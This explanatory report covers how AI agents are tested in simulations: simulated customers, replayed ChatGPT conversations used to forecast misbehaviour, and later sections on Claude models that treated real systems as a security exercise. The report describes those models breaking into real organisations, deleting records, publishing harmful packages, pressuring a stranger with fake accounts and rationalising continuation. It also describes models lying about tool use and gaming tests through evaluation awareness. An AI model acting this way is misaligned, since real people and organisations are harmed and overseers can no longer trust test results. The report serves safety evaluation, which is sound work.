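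But the simple lookup table did better than the team's estimates in seven of the eight sessions of the second cohort. The team ran those sessions in one day and used curtains to control the light, and six of the eight produced identical results in all twelve trials. When so little changes, it is hard to make better predictions than by assuming each device will behave as it did last time. Because the results were so repetitive, the 96 trials also contain much less information than 96 independent ones would.

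Zhan and colleagues suggest that their method may have an advantage when conditions change. In the first cohort, under natural light, it scored better than the lookup table, but three sessions are too few to rule out chance. Testing the idea properly would take many more sessions in which the devices or their surroundings differed from those in the calibration trials.

The team also repeated the basic audit in an office and a second home, with 200 trials in all, and found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled state. The lamp-control software at both sites waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it, so it could not make the same error of recording a change before it happened. The cameras there were too slow to show whether visible effects occurred within a fraction of a second.

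The procedure also worked with other equipment at these extra sites, but the team tested its predictions only in the original home. It also used only harmless devices. Clearing an agent to control a heater would require new physical trials and a way to check the heater other than the camera, because a heating element can stay dangerously hot after its glow is too faint for the camera to detect.

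## Language-model assistants tested with simulated users and replayed conversations

The agent in the bank example would spend much of its time talking to customers, so its simulator has to imitate people as well as accounts. Developers usually have a second language model play the customer. OpenAI has also tried taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. Researchers have checked both methods against what happened with real users.

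### A simulated customer with a hidden task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test with 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of invented orders or bookings. The tools are ordinary code, so the same action always has the same effect. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

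In one task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If only one is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and also wants to know how much each would save. GPT-4 is also told that Davis is in debt and sad, but writes very brief messages. The agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, explain this, and return the bottle.

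The agent passes if its messages contain both amounts and the return is the only change to the database. This check is fast and needs no human judge, but it doesn't cover everything in the policy. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's rules and still pass.

GPT-4 words its requests differently each time, so running a task repeatedly shows how consistent the agent is. If c of n runs succeed, the chance that k runs picked at random all succeeded is

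C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of c. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 75% for a single run but only 54% for two. In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its score for eight successes in a row was about 25%. Newer benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still rely on a simulated customer.

### When people played the customer

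For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task. The team then had 31 language models play the customers, with the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same automatic scoring.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and succeeded in 77.8% of conversations with the easiest one. This difference sets a minimum for the false clearance risk. Out of 1,000 such tests, the agent would pass 778 with that simulator and 636 with people, so at least 142 of the simulated passes (18%) would have failed with a person. The share could be much higher, because the agent may pass different tasks with the simulator than with people.

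Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulated customers being too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained polite words and 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, couldn't identify the order, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The person repeated that it was wrong, but GPT-4o apologised and let the agent add bags to the wrong booking.

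The participants were acting, and people with a real problem may know their own orders better or be more impatient. The team also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants followed their instructions poorly. This probably raised the success rate with people, so the gap could be larger with ordinary customers.

The automatic score is also a source of doubt. Participants reported success in 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those that passed. The participants aren't always right either, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, or call a correct refusal a failure. As with the smart-home lights, the risk depends on what the tester counts as success.

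### Results by difficulty and dialect

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator matters by running the 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four different models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company required 70% for approval, the choice between these two simulators would determine whether the agent passed.

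They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each tried four tasks from a set of 18. The set had three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

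The overall averages agree with the finding that simulated customers make tasks easier, though this result may seem to contradict it. On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with Americans. The first study compared overall success rates, while the second also broke them down by difficulty.

Part of the underestimate also comes from how the researchers chose the hardest tasks. They picked those on which the agent had failed all five simulated runs, so its results with people could only be equal or better. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The average gap was about 5 points in one study and up to 14 in the other, but the studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical.

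An average also hides differences between groups of customers. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap in the table is the average difference between simulated and human success rates across the six levels of difficulty, ignoring its direction:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Gap from simulation |
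|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The last group had only 22 people, so its figures are less certain. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulation matched Indians and AAVE speakers equally poorly (18.9 points) and speakers of Standard American English best (13.0). Success rates in the three other countries did not differ significantly from one another or from the American rates. A bank that tested its agent only with simulated customers could fail to notice that the agent served some real customers much worse than others.

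Simulated and human conversations also tend to fail for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones. They found the user at fault in 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. Developers who fix only the failures they see in simulation may therefore neglect those that start with a confused or incomplete request.

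### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

Zhou and colleagues instructed a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like a person on 50 tasks by revealing information gradually, pushing back and showing frustration. It became less polite, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, measured across difficulty levels, grew from 18 to 29 points.

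Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused human conversations from the 451-person study to compare several ways of giving a simulated customer a personality. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the method that scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour was a worse test than the same model with no personality. It missed the human success rate by 34 points, compared with 21. Its designers had optimised it for the features used in that measure. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which turns a recorded conversation into instructions for the simulator, missed by 12. But with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, their method missed by 35 points and the version with no personality by 21.

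Researchers disagree about why assistants score lower with models trained specifically to act as users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports much lower scores with a simulator trained on real users' messages, and attributes them to weaknesses in the assistants that cooperative simulators had hidden. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with specialised simulators, but blame the simulators for failing to follow their role-playing instructions. Some introduced themselves as the customer service agent, so a low score does not prove that a simulator is realistic.

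Training may still be promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a trained simulator whose success rates differed from human ones by an average of 6.9 points across difficulty levels, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. In the 451-person study, separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points on a similar measure. If the figures are comparable, the trained simulator matched people about as well as people matched each other on this benchmark.

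Developers also need a way to tell whether a simulator is good. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten flaws into simulated users, for example by telling them to approve faulty work or to favour one agent. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected five or six of the ten flaws, and the behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. On one set, simulators that approved faulty work almost always scored higher than unaltered ones.

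The researchers' own measures detected all ten, though they had designed them to fill gaps they found in the others. Even so, ending conversations too early raised some of the scores, because it offset the intact simulator's tendency to talk for longer than real users do, much as one fault offset another in the Blue River groundwater model.

### Replaying real conversations

A simulated customer usually raises only the problems that someone has written into the tests, and test writers can easily leave some out. In a pilot of their certification scheme, Tuan and Sanyal generated scenarios from formal descriptions of each industry's rules. These scenarios covered 48% of the regulatory requirements they checked, compared with 33% for scenarios built around invented types of customer. If testers use past conversations, they don't have to imagine what people will ask.

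Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model count how often each known kind occurs, and use this rate as the forecast.
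5. If the company releases the new model, count misbehaviour in its real conversations in the same way and compare.

The last step is a post-audit like those done on the groundwater models, but its results arrive within weeks. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only users who had allowed it to use their data. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, made-up facts and false claims about using tools.

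### How accurate the forecasts were

The replays were good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. The team compared them with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover only nine kinds of prohibited content. The real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the usual tests in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replays correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

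The comparison is slightly unfair to the usual tests, because three of their six errors concerned extremist content, where they found no violations in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replays score nine out of ten and the usual tests seven out of ten.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Here are four of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
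|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for it was 21 times too low and also got the direction of change wrong. The forecast for lying about tools was excellent. Such lying tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which a forecast of no change would have missed.

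Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. For each kind of misbehaviour, they scored a forecast rate p as

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of replies with that misbehaviour out of N. A lower score is better, and the true rate gives the lowest. The hypothesis failed. The forecasts beat the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, but their average score was slightly worse.

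Common kinds of misbehaviour have the largest effect on this average. The forecasts' big advantage on lying about tools nearly cancelled their disadvantage on made-up facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. The forecasts won 8 of the 11 comparisons in which the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't simply use the replays for those and the old rates for the others.

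Across three releases, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the easy and hard robot tasks, most of this correlation reflects differences that people already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The team also did not finish its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. It registered a first set beforehand, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April 2026. Nobody on the team had seen the real results by then, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to match. The first set did not beat the no-change assumption either.

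### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model differently than they did to the old one. To separate these errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own real conversations. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (rate in replays of old conversations / rate in replays of new ones) × (rate in replays of new ones / real rate).

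The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. Suppose replays of old conversations give a rate of 10, replays of new ones give 20, and the real rate is 15. Using old conversations halves the estimate, and the environment raises it by a third. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is two-thirds of the real rate.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replays with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this, but further forecasts are needed to show how much the fix helps.

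The choice of conversations still matters. The team repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 that outside researchers can use. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of cases, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than guessing but much weaker evidence than recent private data provide.

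### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the agent uses tools. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times during one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI had another language model make up the tools' responses. This model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time in which it could run commands, and past responses from the same tools. It also had read-only access to some network services. The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, then used GPT-5.4 to distinguish the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5%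 of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

A simulator's response can look real and still be wrong. For example, it might report that a file was deleted when the real system would have refused to delete it. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, most kinds of misbehaviour were about as common as in the real sessions, which is more reassuring than realistic-looking responses alone.

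### What replays leave out

Replays are unlikely to reveal very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If the company then handled 100 million conversations, it could expect about ten such failures. Testers could oversample riskier conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but they would need some idea of which conversations are riskier.

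The ChatGPT replays also stop after one reply. In early experiments, longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this may matter little for ordinary chat. It matters more for agents whose actions have lasting effects. If the bank's agent enters a wrong address in March, the harm may appear only when it sends a new card there in June, and a replay of the March conversation would end before then.

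Old conversations also contain few examples of things that only the new model can do. If the bank's previous assistant could answer questions but not move money, customers would rarely have asked it to make transfers. Replaying their conversations would provide little evidence about how the new assistant handles transfers, which may be its most dangerous use. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models and do not show that the method works when a new model gains abilities like this.

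Errors by the grading model are another problem, because the same model assesses replies both before and after release. If it can't recognise some kind of deception, both counts will exclude it, and the forecast will look accurate. The grader also relies on the assistant's written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, and future models' reasoning might not reveal their intentions.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

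A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it decides that nothing around it is real. Williams and colleagues therefore measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for any reasoning about how it was being monitored or graded:

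| Sign of evaluation awareness | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judged it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning stated that it was a test of alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about monitoring or grading | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

In the replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The ordinary tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Replays avoid most such clues because real people wrote the messages. Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

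This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 seldom treated the replays as tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and might treat the replay as a test because the earlier replies were unlike its own.

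## Language models that treated the real internet as a simulation

In 2026, several language models reached the real internet during security exercises, treated it as part of the exercise, and broke into the systems of real companies.

### What happened in the exercises

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. In these "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that models had gained access to three real organisations instead. The prompt described the setting as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines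 connected.

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How its written reasoning described them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
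| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

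The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the task. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to measure the models' full abilities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

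Other companies had incidents too. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who thinks people have lumped together failures with different causes. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents on a mistaken belief and a configuration error. It had told the models in their prompt that they had no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a model could reasonably mistake a real system for a fake one. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

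In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It now also blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

If the July explanation is correct and a mistaken belief caused the attacks, a model that sees clear signs of the real internet should stop. To test this, Anthropic cut off the transcript of Mythos 5's run just before the model committed to its harmful plan, edited the latest results to look more real or more fake, and let the model continue many times. With more realistic results, the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of continuations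 whichever version it saw.

Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when the edited text stated explicitly that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of continuations. Its beliefs about the setting therefore had some effect on its actions.

A recent reminder of which systems were in scope also worked. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

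Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had seen far more of the real internet. When it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when Anthropic promised that the operators wouldn't read the answer.

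In another comparison, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the run one at a time, and they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described such results as real in only 1% of its actions. This gap is less damning than it seems, because the model in the run had been told that it had no internet access and the separate copies had not. Suppose a model starts 99% sure that its setting is fake because the prompt says so, and then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still be 91% sure that the setting is fake. After three independent signs of that strength, it should be 91% sure that the setting is real. The false prompt can therefore excuse some early mistakes but probably not hundreds of later ones, even allowing that a very thorough replica would produce many realistic signs at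 once.

The edited transcripts are better evidence because every version contained the same false prompt, but they also have weaknesses. The model was continuing a run in which it had already gone outside the exercise, another model invented the results of its further actions, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic also found that the wording of a question changed the answers.

The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to enter the company's system. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of continuations in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Its error was about permission, and making the setting more or less realistic would not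 have corrected it.

The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the instructions gave it an acceptable way to end a broken task, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

### An independent test of the same behaviour

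AISI investigated its own incident separately. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task. They added up to 16 statements that made it increasingly clear that the owner of the software project was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

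Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. When the question was only whether the project's owner was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. A company that certified an agent by asking what it would do could therefore get the right answers from an agent that acts differently.

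Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the owner simulated. It sometimes cited the 2026 date, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. Ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. In October, METR staff published a review of Anthropic's wider assessment of risk, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on that risk report, so it does not independently check the account of the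 incidents.

### Replaying the situation in a simulator

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built a simulated version of them. A language model acting as an automated auditor set security exercises on a realistic but fake internet. The only solution to each exercise lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting harmful software or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The last two figures each have a margin of error of about 7 points, so they don't show which of the two newer models is safer.

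AISI ran a similar evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. It reported how often each model went as far as trying to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both evaluations found far higher rates for Mythos 5 than for the other models, which is good evidence that it was unusually reckless. Their rates for the newer models differ by a factor of 30 or more, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action. Anthropic's auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised Anthropic's rates. Neither evaluation measured how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.

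The problem also appeared outside security work. A model couldn't finish some simulated software and data tasks without testing the limits of its isolated environment. On these tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### A belief that is true in the test

In Anthropic's security replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the setting was fake. They were correct, so their actions do not show that they would do the same to a real company. Anthropic names this as a confound that it can't remove.

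For a model that causes severe harm only after calling its setting fake, the rate of harm is

P(harm) = P(calls the setting fake) × P(harm | calls the setting fake).

Suppose a model calls the replica fake in 60% of runs and acts harmfully in half of those, so its rate of harmful action is 30%. If it calls the real internet fake only 2% of the time, and still acts harmfully in half of those cases, its rate there would be 1%. If it can't tell the two apart and calls the real internet fake just as often, its rate there would also be 30%. Running the replication more times could not show which rate is right, because every run takes place in a simulation.

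The transcripts from the real incidents avoid part of this problem because they contain results from the real internet. Anthropic had the newer models continue these transcripts for one turn each. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 always declined to continue and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But at the key point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always continued. A single turn continuing another model's work also doesn't predict what the newer models would do over a whole run of their own.

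### How training may teach models to expect a simulation

Anthropic suggests that training may explain why models were so ready to call the internet fake. Much of their training takes place in mock environments, such as copies of websites and office software, where their actions affect nobody. A model trained this way may learn to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. During training the assumption is nearly always correct, so nothing there would expose it as a bad habit. (Habitat's robots learned in much the same way that sliding along walls cost them nothing.)

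Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable.

This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it may seem. The behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so the training doesn't appear to have rewarded it consistently. Other models also trained in mock environments but did not become as reckless. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, although it now thinks it was a mistake to leave out some training tasks designed to teach proper limits. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning,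 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

Even a well-founded guess that a setting is fake wouldn't justify the harm. At one point in the replays, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% when Anthropic asked why it was proceeding. If the lower figures were right, one or two of every hundred such attacks would hit a real company just to complete an exercise.

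### Two opposite errors in a test result

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct, from simulation awareness, its belief that the surrounding systems are fake. The first can make a test too lenient, and the second can make it too harsh. For example, the bank's agent might refuse a suspicious transfer because it suspects a test, or approve it because it believes the money isn't real.

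Here are two invented agents that each recognise 80% of simulated tests and mistake real work for a test 5% of the time:

| Agent | Misbehaves in tests | Misbehaves in real use |
|---|---|---|
| A: misbehaves in 5% of runs, but never when it suspects a test | 1% | 4.75% |
| B: misbehaves in 30% of runs when it thinks the setting is fake, and never otherwise | 24% | 1.5% |

A developer who relied on the tests would choose agent A, which is about three times as likely as agent B to misbehave in real use. The tests overstate how often agent B misbehaves in real use, but it still does so when it mistakes a real setting for a fake one. Both effects can occur in the same model, and they may partly cancel out in its score.

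Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model had said that its setting was fake, since models said the same thing while attacking real people. This is sensible advice for finding failures, but it doesn't make the rate of bad behaviour in simulation an estimate of the real rate.

### How common awareness is in current models

Developers usually publish a system card describing a new model's safety tests. In a September 2026 addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, a figure that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. In these cases, the model was doing real work but showed signs of thinking that its surroundings were fake. If the rate applied to each task, a company that gave its agents a million tasks would see this in about 7,600 of them. Most of these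 cases would presumably cause no harm.

Awareness of being in a simulation is much more common in some tests. In 89% of its runs on AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figure was 24% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, but its high awareness makes it hard to say what it would do on the real internet, so AISI left it out of its main analysis of the July incident.

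The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from the models being safer and how much from their recognising the test.

A model's written reasoning may also understate its awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Still, Anthropic notes that evaluations in Mythos 5's system card show models don't always write down everything they are thinking.

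Developers and outside reviewers have disagreed about how much this matters. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly on the grounds that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

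### Making the tests more realistic

Small details can reveal a simulation. Anthropic's auditor wrote the messages supposedly from people, and a model might notice that they read like a language model's work. OpenAI's replays avoid many such clues by using real conversations, and GPT-5.2 seldom mentioned a test in them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated working environment for agents. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish its records from those of real deployment. This is encouraging, though a model might still become suspicious because of what the scenario asks it to do.

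Anthropic is adding tests with thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents working together. Its earlier tests gave no warning of the incidents, partly because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real or simulated.

Connecting a test to the real internet would make it more realistic, but the incidents show the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testing partners to block internet access by default, confirm the block before every evaluation, and monitor runs in real time. Partners should also check that each task can be solved, because a model whose target is offline tends to look elsewhere. Every prompt should state which systems the model may touch and phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures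 the machine. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, which would give the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

More realistic simulations make a model less likely to behave well merely because it has spotted a test. But if developers also train models in them, the real world will look more like the places where harmful actions had no consequences. A model that is careful only when it thinks its surroundings are real could then become more dangerous. Anthropic's remedy is to make some ordinary training tasks impossible and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. A model that learned this well would stop in both simulations and the real world, so testers would have less need to know which one it thought it was in.

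## How much simulated evidence should count in a deployment decision

The manager deciding whether to deploy the bank's agent can't wait for a perfect simulator. Medical device engineers make similar decisions, and they have a written rule for how good a simulator must be before anyone relies on it.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

A model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences if the decision is wrong. This rule comes from *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard usually called V&V 40.

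A manufacturer first states the context of use, which is the question the model will help answer and the conditions it will cover. It then judges the model's influence, which is the weight the model carries relative to other evidence such as laboratory tests. It also judges the decision consequence, which is the harm a wrong answer could cause.

Suppose the bank's agent only tells customers when branches open, and staff have also tried it themselves. The mock bank then has little influence on the decision and a mistake by the agent does little harm, so a crude simulator is good enough. If the agent moves money without approval and the mock bank supplies the only evidence, both influence and consequence are high. Without improving the simulator, the manager can reduce the consequence of an error by having staff approve each transfer, and reduce the mock bank's influence by running a month's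 trial on employees' accounts.

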